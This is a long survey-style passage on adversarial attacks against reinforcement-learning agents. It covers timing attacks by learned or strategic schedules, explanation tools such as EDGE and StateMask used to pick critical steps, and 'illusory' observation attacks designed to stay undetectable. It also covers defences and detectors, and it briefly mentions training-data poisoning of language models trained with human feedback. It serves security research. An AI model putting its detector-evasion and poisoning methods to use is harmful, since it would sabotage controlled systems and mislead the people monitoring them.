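The success rate is the share of perturbations that changed the victim's action. Three attacks on a Pong agent illustrate the measure. The first altered 56% of steps, lowered the agent's score to −9.38 and was rated 0.58. The second altered 15%, lowered the score to −8.69 and was rated 0.78. The third altered only 4% but lowered the score the most, to −11.44, and was rated 0.86.

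Li and colleagues then compared three ways of timing the same perturbation method, a multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method called PGD:

| Game | Uniform | Strategically-timed | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Seaquest | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Boxing | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Fishing Derby | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The learned attacker scored highest in all five games, but it had trained on the same score used for the comparison. The "uniform" column can't be an attack on every step, because such an attack has an attack rate of 1 and could never score above 0.5. To score 0.81 in Pong, the uniform attack must have left at least about 60% of the steps unattacked.

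A more serious flaw in the measure is that an attacker can score about 0.5 without harming the victim. An attacker that changes one harmless action and then stops has a success rate of 1 and an attack rate near zero. Li and colleagues take scores around 0.5 as a sign that an attacker trained on one game keeps some of its ability in another, but an attacker that did almost nothing could score the same.

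Fine-tuning the victims against a trained attacker that used one method of computing perturbations gave them much less protection against another method. The fine-tuned Pong agent scored 19.94 under the PGD attack and 19.87 without it. In Fishing Derby, the Carlini–Wagner attack still cut the fine-tuned agent's score from 31.34 to 10.31.

Learning when to attack can also do more damage than attacking every frame. *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qiaoben, Zhou et al., 2021) introduced the Tentative Frame Attack for continuous control. It kept the method of computing perturbations fixed, trained only the choice of frames, and outperformed attacking every frame. As in the grid world described earlier, a constant untargeted attack can accidentally keep the victim away from a worse outcome, which an attacker who can wait avoids.

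In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben and colleagues prove that a timed, untargeted attack may be unable to cause the worst outcome, even with perfect timing. At each state, the attack can either leave the victim alone or apply its one perturbation, so the victim has at most two possible actions. If the worst outcome requires a third, the attack can't cause it.

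*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a team of agents that strikes one agent and then attacks others. For each possible starting time, the attacker estimates the total fall in Q-value over the first strike and the steps after it. The attacker then picks a starting time at random, with higher odds for larger falls. The team trains against these attacks to learn how to recover from them.

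### Scattered steps or one window

All of these methods assume that an attacker can intervene whenever the moment is right. Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, consider this unrealistic. An attacker may have access to a robot's sensor data only briefly, and many timing methods take too long to compute a perturbation in that time. Their attack, SequΛ, can alter only a few consecutive steps. On MuJoCo robots, it did as much damage as attacks spread over separate steps. They also found situations where attacking at isolated critical moments did not do enough damage.

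*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) studies the same question for an attacker who jams the link between a controller and its motors. Unlike an observation attack, jamming blocks the controller's commands, and the motors repeat the last one they received while the link is down. The targets were a textbook controller and three trained ones, each tested on a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a simulated drone.

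Their analysis starts from a quantity V that measures how far the system is from balance. The system crashes when V reaches V_crit. Let G be the largest factor by which the square root of V can grow during one jammed tick of the clock. After N jammed ticks, V is at most V₀G²ᴺ, so a crash requires

N ≥ log(V_crit/V₀) / (2 log G)

For the pendulum, G is 1.22 and log(V_crit/V₀) is 3.29, which gives 8.3, so the attacker needs at least nine ticks. A working controller shrinks V during every gap between jams, so for a fixed N, the upper limit on V is highest when the attacker jams in one unbroken block.

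The upper limit on the damage comes from a simplified, linear model, and the actual damage can be lower. In the full nonlinear simulation, crashing the pendulum in 95% of episodes took 30 ticks of continuous jamming. A trained attacker settled on a single block of jamming against the textbook controller on the pendulum and the cart. But on the drone, it split its jamming into 1.79 blocks on average and caused a crash in every episode with 0.76 seconds of jamming. A simple rule that jammed in one long block caused a crash in only 58% of episodes and used 2.07 seconds in those. The drone can crash by tilting, drifting sideways or leaving its height range, which probably gave the trained attacker more ways to exploit timing.

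Against two of the trained drone controllers, bursts at fixed intervals worked better than learned timing. They needed only 0.60 and 0.64 seconds of jamming, compared with 1.07 and 1.24 seconds for the trained attacker, because they happened to coincide with the times when those controllers sent commands. A controller that sends commands at regular intervals might therefore be safer if it varied its timing slightly, although Haroon and colleagues did not test this.

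According to *CIVA*, an agent whose memory combines many past frames is less affected by a single altered frame, which favours longer attacks. The opposite might also happen, with one false observation entering the memory and distorting many later decisions. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of the world, includes attacks on every nth frame to check for this. Which effect dominates probably depends on how quickly the agent's memory fades.

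### Does attacking less often hide an attack?

Researchers usually justify selective timing partly as a way to avoid detection. Lin and colleagues write that an attacker who perturbs every observation is more likely to be caught, and Sun and colleagues say the same about altering too many steps. Li and colleagues state that detectors struggle when attacks are few, but the 2020 paper they cite for this only counted steps. Haroon and colleagues measured jamming time. None of the four groups ran a detector, so their experiments did not test the claim, though it may well be true in many cases.

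Attacking less often helps an attacker avoid detection a great deal when the detector is weak, but very little when it is strong. Suppose a detector checks each frame separately and catches an altered one 5% of the time. If its errors are independent, an attacker who alters 100 frames goes undetected in about 0.6% of episodes, while one who alters two goes undetected in 90%. If the detector instead catches 90% of altered frames, the attacker who alters two goes undetected in only 1% of episodes.

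Choosing when to attack helps most against tests that need several readings. With the survey robots' settings, one false reading with a difference of 2.7 escapes the single-reading test and raises the CUSUM sum from zero to only 1.01. A second in a row brings the sum to 2.02, which is above the threshold of about 1.6 and triggers the alarm. CUSUM therefore catches an attacker limited to consecutive steps more easily than one who can spread out the same interventions, even if both do equal damage.

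Well-timed strikes can also be easier to detect than badly timed ones. Suppose the defender has a second, trustworthy camera and knows which action the victim would normally choose. In the Pong example, the agent moves down only 1% of the time when the ball is about to reach its paddle. If the attacker always forces that action, seeing it adds log(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats to the log-likelihood ratio. The same move while the ball is at the far end adds log(1/0.31) = 1.2 nats. The strategically-timed rule picks the steps where the victim's normal action is easiest to predict. Li and colleagues mention attackers who sacrifice damage for stealth by striking only when the Q-values are close together.

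The effects of a strike can remain visible after it is over. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a backdoor detector that examines observations and actions together. After an adaptive attacker designed a trigger to fool one version, the researchers updated the detector. In Breakout, the updated version still ranked attacked cases above clean ones 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper attributes this partly to the planted actions, which lead the agent into unusual situations that the trigger can't disguise. The same should apply to a car that leaves the road after one altered frame, but the alarm would come too late to prevent it. The antagonist attack needed at most five steps on the MuJoCo robots, or about 20 milliseconds.

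Attack rate can rank attacks in the wrong order because it depends on how long the episode lasts. In one set of cart-and-pole runs by Haroon and colleagues, continuous jamming crashed the system in 0.64 seconds, for an attack rate of 100%. Regular bursts took 1.32 seconds, for a rate of 49%. Both attackers jammed the link for about 0.65 seconds in total, so the bursts look twice as stealthy only because the system took twice as long to crash.

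A defender can use the same timing rules to decide when to check for attacks. If reading a second sensor at every step is impractical, the controller could read it only when the gap between its best and worst actions is large. In the Pong experiment by Sun and colleagues, the strategically-timed attack targeted only 9% of steps. The defender should calculate the gap from a prediction based on earlier frames, since an altered observation could make a critical step look harmless. An attacker who knew about these checks could attack at other steps, but mistakes there usually harm the victim less.

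## Using explanations of an agent to time and aim attacks

Tools that help engineers understand a trained agent's behaviour can also help an attacker decide when and where to strike. Some rank the time steps of an episode by how strongly each one affected the final reward, and an attacker can use this ranking to choose when to attack. Others rank the parts of a single observation, such as pixels or joint positions, by how strongly each one affects the agent's next action, and an attacker can use this ranking to choose what to change. In Pong, the top steps might be the ten frames before the ball reaches the paddle, and the top inputs might be the pixels around the ball in one of those frames.

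### Ranking steps from recorded games

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, ranked steps without access to the victim's network or value estimates. They used only recordings of states, actions and rewards. Their method learns to predict the final reward of an episode, and the weights of the predictor then give the importance of each step:

1. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, turns the state and action at each step into a short list of numbers. It also produces one such list for the whole episode.
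2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, assigns a number fₜ to each step t. It treats two steps as similar if they resemble each other or if they come from similar episodes.
3. A linear model predicts the final reward as w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T, where T is the number of steps.

A large weight wₜ marks step t as important. The version used for attacks has the same weights for every episode, so it ranks positions in the episode, such as step 40 or step 75, rather than situations, such as the ball being near the paddle.

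Guo and colleagues used explanations of 2,000 episodes that the victim had won to pick the steps that were most often critical, usually 30. They then tested an attack in 500 new games by forcing the victim to take a random action at each of those steps. Because the steps are chosen in advance, the attacker doesn't need to watch the game, but the attack can work only if the victim's games unfold at a similar pace. A defender could probably disrupt it by delaying the start of each episode by a random number of steps.

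The victims played Pong and two games between simulated humanoid robots. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the victim tries to reach a line that a blocker defends, and in Kick-And-Defend, it takes a penalty kick. The baselines were four other explanation methods that learned to predict the reward from the same recordings. The table shows the change in the victim's win rate, in percentage points.

| Game | Steps attacked | EDGE | Best rival |
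|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10 | −61.9 | −13.2 |
| Pong | 30 | −65.5 | −30.3 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 10 | −9.6 | −9.7 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 30 | −35.1 | −33.9 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 10 | −8.7 | −6.6 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 30 | −43.5 | −41.2 |

In Pong, attacking ten well-chosen steps did nearly as much damage as attacking 30. The second-best method in Pong, at −30.3 points, relied on a predictor that couldn't recognise lost games, although two rivals with accurate predictors did no better. In the other two games, EDGE's lead over the best rival at 30 steps was small enough to be chance (p = 0.35 and 0.28 in the supplement to *EDGE*, from three runs of each experiment).

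Predicting the reward accurately does not guarantee a good ranking of steps by importance. In Pong, once the ball has passed the paddle, the lost point is easy to predict, but no action can prevent it. In one lost episode, EDGE marked the last few steps, where the agent misses the ball, as the most important. Some of these steps may only show the result of an earlier mistake.

Guo and colleagues also devised a test of explanation fidelity, meaning how well an explanation identifies what really drives the agent's result. They take the longest unbroken run among the top-ranked steps and replay the recorded episode up to the start of that run. They then force random actions until the run ends and let the agent finish the game. With the sign used in later work, where higher is better, the score is

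log(change in reward / largest possible change) − log(length of run / length of episode)

If ten random actions in a 200-step episode turn a win into a loss, the score is log 1 − log 0.05, or about 3.0.

This test is a small attack, so an explanation that scores well on it is very likely to be good for timing attacks. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) calls it paradoxical that better explanations can make agents more vulnerable. This seems less paradoxical given that the test and the attack are nearly the same experiment, differing mainly in that the attack applies the ranking to games the explanation method has not seen.

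### Finding the steps that do not matter

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, approached the problem from the other side. They trained a second network, the mask network, to find the steps at which the victim's choice of action doesn't matter. At each step the mask network reads the current state and either lets the victim's action through or replaces it with a random one. Its objective is to

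minimise |η(masked victim) − η(victim)|

while masking at least a set share of the steps. Here η is the expected total discounted reward. The steps that the network is least likely to mask are the critical ones.

EDGE looks for patterns in recordings, whereas StateMask changes actions and measures what happens, so StateMask is less likely to mistake a consequence for a cause. Its mask network also takes the state as input, so it can rank new situations as they arise, without a timetable.

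The absolute value in the objective makes training difficult. An obvious approach is to push the masked victim's reward up whenever it is too low and down whenever it is too high, but the reward can then swing back and forth around the target without settling. Cheng and colleagues instead require each update to satisfy

η(old) ≤ η(new) ≤ 2η(victim) − η(old)

If the victim averages 0.8 and the masked victim averages 0.6, the next version of the masked victim is allowed to score anything from 0.6 to 1.0, so the gap can't grow. The training algorithm only approximates this rule, but it worked fairly well in ten games. The final gap averaged 5.2% of the victim's reward, and the largest was 15%, in the card game DouDizhu.

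A network that masked nothing would also have a gap of zero, so the training objective includes a bonus for masking. Cheng and colleagues set the bonus to zero in five of the ten games, including StarCraft II, so nothing in the objective encouraged masking there. In the two games where they varied the bonus, its size had little effect on fidelity. They acknowledge that the method can miss critical steps whose effects cancel out, such as one that helps the victim and another that hurts it by the same amount.

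The steps StateMask picks out mostly make sense to a person. In Pong, they are the frames in which the ball approaches the victim's paddle. In one game of Connect 4, they were the first move and the last two. In StarCraft II, a strategy game about building an army, they were the opening moves that set up the economy. The last steps there hardly mattered, because the army attacks automatically once it has won the main battle.

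Cheng and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the 10% of steps at which to force random actions. Besides StateMask and EDGE, they tried the raw value V(s) and the lazy gap, which comes from a method called LazyMDP:

lazy gap = maxₐ Q(s,a) − average of Q(s,a) over all actions

The table gives the change in the victim's win rate in percentage points. Breakthrough is a board game in which players race to move a piece to the far side.

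| Game | StateMask | EDGE | Lazy gap | Raw value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −84.9 | −63.0 | −36.2 | −0.4 |
| Breakthrough | −88.7 | −6.5 | −18.9 | −18.0 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.9 | −2.6 | −28.9 | −14.8 |
| Connect 4 | −35.4 | −33.3 | −22.6 | −26.3 |
| DouDizhu | −29.9 | −0.3 | −25.2 | −18.6 |
| StarCraft II | −83.0 | −70.0 | −72.0 | −77.3 |

Each Pong game in this experiment was a single rally, and the victim won about 91% of games when it wasn't attacked. Attacks timed with StateMask cut its win rate to about 6%.

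Good timing helps most when the attacker can control only a few steps, because at higher attack rates the choice of method often makes little difference. When the attacker controlled 30% of the steps, all four methods lowered the StarCraft II win rate by 97 points. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, every method except EDGE lowered the win rate by about 62 points, probably because it could fall no further.

EDGE did much worse in You-Shall-Not-Pass when Cheng and colleagues tested it than in its own paper. Guo and colleagues reported a fall of 35.1 points from attacking 30 steps in episodes of up to 200 steps. Cheng and colleagues measured a fall of only 11.7 points even at a 30% attack rate, although the two groups share several authors and took their victim from the same public collection. Neither figure should be treated as a settled measure of EDGE's performance in that game.

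### What explanations add to value signals

In theory, the lazy gap is hard to beat for a single random action. In the earlier example, the Q-values 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5 average 0.23, so the lazy gap is 0.67. If the Q-values are accurate, this is exactly the reward the victim can expect to lose when a random action replaces its best one and the victim then plays normally, so no explanation can give a better estimate of that loss.

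StateMask's large lead in Pong and Breakthrough must therefore have another cause. The Q-values may have been inaccurate, since the victims in those games don't compute them and Cheng and colleagues had to approximate them. Another possibility is that the attack forces many random actions and the lazy gap, like the strategically-timed rule, misses combinations of mistakes. The mask network trains on episodes with many random actions, so it can learn which combinations are harmful. The experiments don't separate these two possible causes.

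Raw value is a much weaker guide. In Pong, attacks timed by value reduced the victim's performance by 0.4 points at a 10% attack rate, 7.1 at 20% and 70.1 at 30%. Cheng and colleagues note that a value network tends to give similar values to long runs of neighbouring states. An attacker who ranks steps by value may therefore use the first 20% of steps on quiet stretches, such as those after a winning shot, and reach the critical steps only at 30%.

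Neither the StateMask paper nor the EDGE paper, including their supplements, compares its attack with the same number of random actions at random times. For Pong, the failure of raw value partly makes up for this, since it shows that badly timed random actions do almost no harm. The missing comparison matters more for StarCraft II, where random timing might have worked about as well. The victim lost between 70 and 83 points with each of four quite different rankings, and the standard deviation across three runs was as high as 14.

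### Ranking situations by risk

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) ranks situations by danger rather than by reward. It trains one estimator, Q_task, to predict the victim's future reward and another, Q_risk, to predict its future safety violations, such as collisions. Neither requires access to the victim's network. It then groups similar states and draws the victim's policy as a graph. Each node is a group of states, labelled with a plain-English description and its estimated risk and reward. Each arrow is an action, labelled with the probability that it leads to the next group.

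Shefin and colleagues attacked a victim whose task was to steer to a goal without hitting obstacles. They collected 500 episodes and marked the states in which Q_risk exceeded a threshold for the action the victim chose. In those states, they forced the victim to take actions from a policy they had already trained to cause violations. Attacking half of the states in the high-risk groups reduced the victim's safety by about 72%, where safety is the share of the maximum episode length during which the agent acts safely.

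That 50% is a share of the high-risk states, not of all time steps, so it isn't comparable with the 10% in the StateMask experiments. The experiment also lacks a comparison with attacks on low-risk states. The forced actions came from a harmful policy, so it is unclear how much of the damage was due to the explanation.

### Explanations of what the agent looks at

A saliency map scores each input by how much changing it would change the agent's output. One common version uses the same gradient as the fast gradient sign method, but keeps its size as well as its direction. An attacker who has the victim's network and can change every pixel gains little from such a map. The map is more useful to an attacker who can change only a few inputs, or who must act through something the victim observes.

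The survey by Cheng and colleagues describes a 2020 attack by Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues on a team of cooperating agents. The attacker used saliency to perturb one member's observations, and the whole team's performance fell significantly.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used saliency to train the adversarial policy of an opponent. Their attacker doesn't know the victim's network but can see its observations and actions. From these, the attacker trains one model to predict the victim's next observation and another to imitate the victim's policy. The opponent then trains with the usual PPO objective plus an extra term:

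λ × (change in the victim's action − change in the victim's observation)

The term rewards moves by the opponent that make the victim act very differently even though what it sees has hardly changed.

The weight λ comes from saliency. At each step, the attacker takes the victim's observation, keeps only the features that show the opponent, scales them by their saliency and sets everything else to zero. The attacker then feeds the result to the imitation of the victim. If I is the largest difference this makes to the predicted action, the weight is

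λ = 1 / (1 + I)

If the predicted action hardly changes, say I = 0.1, the victim was responding mainly to the opponent, and λ is 0.91. If the victim was responding to something else and I = 4, λ is only 0.2. The attacker then rescales λ to run from 0 to 1. The ranking of inputs therefore controls timing, because the opponent learns to concentrate on the moments when the victim is reacting to it.

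In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the trained opponent won about 60% of games, compared with 50% for an earlier method that used plain PPO. It reached a 50% win rate after 11 million training steps instead of 20 million. In a simulated 3D version of Pong, it won 100% of games, compared with 90% for the earlier method.

Wu and colleagues did include a random control in this study. With random saliency scores, the opponent won only about 40% of games in You-Shall-Not-Pass, compared with about 50% with a constant λ, which uses no scores. Random scores probably did worse because a weight that jumps about makes training less stable. The constant λ therefore gives a fairer estimate of what saliency added, which is 10 percentage points rather than the 20 measured against random scores. This estimate is still uncertain, because Wu and colleagues tried only constants below 0.1, while the saliency-based weight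 ranged up to 1.

### How reliable is a saliency map?

People often read saliency maps as evidence of what an agent has learned. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

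Atrey and colleagues' main example comes from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce around behind it. On one frame, the saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by mirroring the bricks. If the agent did aim at tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel, but it did not, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle.

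This criticism matters less to attackers who perturb pixels. Atrey and colleagues distinguish changes that affect only the pixels from changes that alter the game itself. Saliency methods and ordinary adversarial perturbations mostly make the first kind of change. An attacker who perturbs pixels needs to know which ones affect the agent's output, which a saliency map roughly measures, but not whether the agent "understands" tunnels.

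An attacker who has to change the environment, for example by moving an opponent or putting up a sign, needs to know how the agent will respond to real objects and events. A saliency map is weak evidence of this. The attack by Wu and colleagues changes the environment, so the comparison with random scores is better evidence for it than the saliency maps are. Three saliency methods also gave roughly the same win rate, so the attack doesn't seem to depend on the details of any one of them.

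### What the attacker needs

The attacks based on EDGE, StateMask and xSRL all overwrite the victim's actions. Guo and colleagues present this as an alternative to adding physically unrealistic perturbations to every observation. But an attacker who can overwrite actions, as in the earlier drone example, could do a lot of harm without an explanation of the agent.

Their supplement suggests using the ranking to decide when to perturb observations instead. Such an attack would need less access but might do less damage, because the agent often strongly prefers one action at critical steps, and a small perturbation may not change that preference. These attackers mostly used random actions. An attacker who chose a harmful action for each critical step, as the antagonist in the previous section did, would probably need fewer steps.

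The methods also differ in the preparation they require:

| Method | Preparation | Power during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| EDGE | About 21,500 to 31,900 recorded episodes per game | Forces random actions |
| StateMask | A simulator, queries to the victim, and between 800 and 80 million training steps | Forces random actions |
| xSRL | 500 episodes and a policy already trained to cause harm | Forces harmful actions |
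| Saliency-guided opponent | Up to 20 million steps of play against the victim, with a view of its observations and actions | Plays against the victim |

An attacker with access to the training data could instead use an explanation that ranks training examples by their influence. The survey by Cheng and colleagues describes a 2024 attack of this kind on language models trained with human feedback. The attacker used gradients to find the most influential examples, and altering a small share of them was enough to make the model give harmful responses.

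None of the four methods in the table was tested against a detector. Wu and colleagues keep the change in the victim's observation small, but they do this to ensure that the victim's new action is a mistake rather than a sensible response to a new situation. Forced random actions would probably be easy for some detectors to notice. In Pong, random moves at 10% of the steps would disturb the order of actions that the detector by Tekgul and colleagues checks.

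### Using the same explanations for defence

Developers can use a ranking of steps to find and correct an agent's mistakes. Guo and colleagues replayed lost episodes up to the critical steps and tried random actions there, ten times for each episode. Whenever this turned a loss into a win, they stored the states and actions in a table, which the agent then consulted during play. In Pong, the agent's win rate rose by 2.75 percentage points when they used EDGE to find the critical steps, but fell by 3.66 points when they used one rival explanation method.

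A larger table of stored actions isn't always better. In Pong, doubling the number of attempts to 20 raised the gain to 4.84 points, but 30 attempts reduced it to 0.80. The same state can occur in both lost and won games, so a stored action that helps in one game may hurt in another.

Cheng and colleagues instead restarted training from the critical steps. This raised the Pong win rate by 1.87 points with StateMask and by 0.53 to 1.47 with the other three methods. These gains are much smaller than the 84.9 points that an attacker could take away, but a victim that already wins 91% of rallies can improve by only about nine points. Agents taken from halfway through training gained far more with StateMask, 13.6 points in Pong and 69.0 in Breakthrough. The other three methods gained 65.8 to 68.8 points in Breakthrough, so most of the improvement there may have come simply from more training.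 According to the survey, training only from critical states can make an agent overfit to them, and later work mixes in ordinary starting positions to avoid this.

These gains are in normal play, so they don't show whether a patched agent would resist an attack better. An agent that makes fewer mistakes on its own can still lose when an attacker forces its actions.

Hiding information at critical steps can protect an agent more directly. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a blocker trained as an adversarial policy can win by deliberately falling over, which somehow causes the runner to fall too. EDGE gave these moments high weights in games the runner lost and lower weights in games it won. Guo and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner's observations at those steps, and the runner's win rate rose by 35.3 points. Choosing the steps with rival explanation methods raised it by 8.5 to 25.4 points. Hiding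 an ordinary blocker would probably make the runner easier to stop, so a defender has to know which kind of opponent the agent is facing.

Retraining against the attacker can have a similar drawback. Wu and colleagues retrained their victims against the saliency-guided opponent, and the victims then won more than 95% of games against it. But against an ordinary opponent, they won only 16% of games in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 41% in Pong. Wu and colleagues suspect that including games against ordinary opponents in the retraining would help.

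Shefin and colleagues use xSRL to protect an agent without retraining it. Whenever Q_risk for the agent's chosen action exceeds a threshold, a shield replaces that action with one from a separate safety policy. They tested three safety methods under the attack described above. The best method kept the agent almost as safe as it was before the attack, while the unprotected agent's safety fell the most.

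The explanations behind these repairs can be inaccurate. The xSRL graph correctly predicted 63% of the unprotected agent's actions in normal operation and 43% under attack. Its risk estimates had errors of 33% to 63% across five versions of the agent. A developer can still use such a graph to decide where to look for problems, but a low-risk label does not prove that a situation is safe.

People seem to find the explanations useful. In most cases, at least 70% of participants in a study of xSRL could pick the safer of two agents, but they did about as well with an older type of graph that lacked the risk estimates. In a smaller survey, 71% of 41 participants preferred StateMask's choice of critical steps to those of three other methods when the agent was well trained, and 59% did when it was weaker. Neither study measured whether people could find and fix a vulnerability faster.

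### Would keeping explanations secret help?

In their survey, Cheng and colleagues advise researchers to consider the security implications before making an explanation system public, especially in safety-critical or competitive settings. An explanation service could save an attacker a lot of work. If it returned Q-values or saliency scores on request, it would also reveal more than the victim's actions do.

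Withholding an explanation doesn't stop an attacker from producing one. EDGE needs only recordings, and StateMask needs only a simulator and the ability to query the victim for its actions. The critics in xSRL can be trained on any fixed policy from its behaviour. Keeping the network secret didn't help against the saliency-guided opponent either, which performed about the same when Wu and colleagues replaced their imitation of the victim with its real network.

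Limiting access to recordings and queries would probably protect agents better. EDGE used more than 20,000 episodes for each of the three games in the table above. That many may be hard to collect from a robot in private use but easy to collect from an agent that plays online. A limit on queries would protect some agents much better than others, since StateMask took 80 million training steps for StarCraft II but only 20,000 for Pong.

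An attacker without any access to the victim could also apply an explanation method to a stand-in agent trained on the same task. How well this works should depend on the task. Guo and colleagues found that EDGE gave different explanations for different policies in You-Shall-Not-Pass, so a stand-in's ranking of time steps might be misleading there. In Pong, the moments before the ball reaches the paddle are critical for any agent, and an attacker can work that out without an explanation tool.

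## False observations that obey the environment's dynamics

Most observation attacks choose each false frame for the harm it does at that moment. Nothing ties one false frame to the next, so a sequence can break the environment's rules even when every frame in it looks normal. CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, gives a simple example. Suppose the cart is rolling slowly to the right and an attacker alters the position that the victim reads. The numbers are made up:

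| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position (metres) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Position shown | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.32 | −0.07 |

A filter that checked the readings one at a time would accept all four, because the cart is often at those positions. But the steps are a fiftieth of a second apart, and the cart would have to move at almost 20 metres per second to get from 0.30 to −0.09 in that time. Franzmeyer and colleagues found jumps like this in episodes attacked by earlier methods, and designed illusory attacks to avoid them.

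To be undetectable, they argue, an attack has to meet three conditions:

- Every observation is one that the environment can produce.
- Each observation follows the previous observation and action as often as it normally would.
- Observations from further back give no extra help in predicting the next one.

To illustrate the third condition, suppose a robot enters a hall through the left or right door at random, then leaves by the stairs or the lift at random. An attacker who always shows the stairs after the left door and the lift after the right one doesn't change how often each one-step transition occurs. A detector that compares each observation only with the previous one would therefore miss the pattern, but one that looked two steps back would find it.

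### The attack as a constrained problem

Let P₀ be the distribution of everything the victim observes and does in a normal episode, and P₁ the same distribution under attack. An illusory attack is a rule for choosing false observations that solves

minimise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to KL(P₀‖P₁) ≤ ε

Here ε limits the divergence, not the size of the change to an observation. The definition allows a perturbation budget as well but doesn't require one. The divergence covers the whole record, so it includes all three conditions, and the bound given earlier limits how well any detector can do with that record. An attack with ε = 0 is called a perfect illusory attack.

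Franzmeyer and colleagues use a one-step environment to illustrate the problem. It starts in the first of two states with probability 1/3 and in the second with probability 2/3, and each state has one right action. The returns they report are consistent with a payoff of 2 for the right action in the first state, 1/2 for the right action in the second and 0 for a wrong action. Without an attack, the victim earns 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1 on average.

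With ε = 0, the victim must still see the second state two-thirds of the time. The first state occurs in only a third of episodes, so even if the attacker lies about it every time, half of the victim's observations of the second state must be true. The attacker's best plan is to lie every time in the first state and half the time in the second. The victim then acts correctly in only one-third of episodes, when it is in the second state and sees the truth, and it earns 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

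To bring the return down to 0, the attacker has to lie every time. The victim then sees the first state in two-thirds of episodes instead of one-third, and the divergence is

(1/3) ln[(1/3)/(2/3)] + (2/3) ln[(2/3)/(1/3)] = (1/3) ln 2 ≈ 0.23 nats

The paper puts this value at about 0.11, roughly half of what the formula gives. The table adds an attack between the two extremes.

| Lies in first state | Lies in second state | Victim sees first state | Return | Divergence (nats) |
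|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Always | Half the time | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Always | Three-quarters of the time | 1/2 | 1/12 | 0.057 |
| Always | Always | 2/3 | 0 | 0.23 |

A defender could learn very little from a single episode of constant lying. But a defender who recorded 23 episodes and checked which state appeared more often would be wrong less than 5% of the time. No number of recorded observations would reveal the attack in the second row.

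The defender could still catch that attack by checking the rewards, since a victim that takes the action that seems right but receives no reward has been misled. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim has no trustworthy reward signal after deployment, which is often true because many agents need a reward only during training.

### Training with an adjustable penalty

Real tasks are too large to solve this way, so the attacker trains with a method called dual ascent. It replaces the limit on divergence with a penalty, and the attacker minimises

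expected return + λ × [KL(P₀‖P₁) − ε]

The weight λ is adjusted during training. If D is the current estimate of the divergence and α is a step size, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + α(D − ε))

λ rises when the attack breaks the limit, which forces the attacker to be more careful, and falls when the attack is well within the limit, which lets the attacker do more damage. In the one-step example, an attacker with λ below 1/3 does best by always lying. At λ = 0.75, the best plan is to lie three-quarters of the time in the second state, and this share approaches one-half as λ grows. With ε = 0.057, λ would therefore settle at about 0.75.

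An earlier version of the paper used a fixed weight, and any value from 1 to 1,000 gave similar results. Below 1, the attack was no longer illusory, and above 1,000, the attacker did not change the observations.

The divergence is hard to compute because the victim's record doesn't include the true states, so the record's probability under attack is an average over every hidden sequence of states that could have produced it. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore use an upper bound that they can estimate from sampled episodes. Keeping this bound below ε also keeps the true divergence below ε.

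Jensen's inequality gives one such bound. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so averaging logarithms over the hidden states can only overstate the divergence, sometimes by a large amount. In the one-step example, this bound is infinite for the perfect attack, because an attacker who always lies in the first state never shows that state when it is true. Using this cautious estimate can therefore rule out attacks that no detector could find.

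The experiments on larger tasks instead used the squared prediction error described earlier, averaged over the last 50 steps, so ε there is a tolerance for prediction error rather than a true limit on KL divergence. Training the attack took four million steps, or 10 to 20 hours on one consumer graphics card, compared with 6 to 12 hours for an ordinary trained adversary. Once trained, the two attacks take the same time to run.

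### Inventing a whole episode

The invented episodes described earlier are perfect illusory attacks, and an attacker can build them without any training. In CartPole, the starting positions are symmetric around zero, so a pole that leans slightly left is as likely as one that leans slightly right. The attacker can show the victim the mirror image of the true start and let the simulator continue from there, so that the victim balances the simulated pole while the real one falls.

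Franzmeyer and colleagues compare illusory attacks with playing recorded footage to a security camera's operator, and with Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged industrial equipment. A recording doesn't react to the victim's actions, so a victim could expose it by making an unusual move and watching for the effect. That test fails against a simulated episode, because the simulator responds to every action.

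A perfect illusory attack isn't always possible. The paper describes a small maze in which moving up and then right leads to the goal from either starting point. A victim that always makes those two moves doesn't use its observations, so false ones can't affect its actions.

### Results on four simulated tasks

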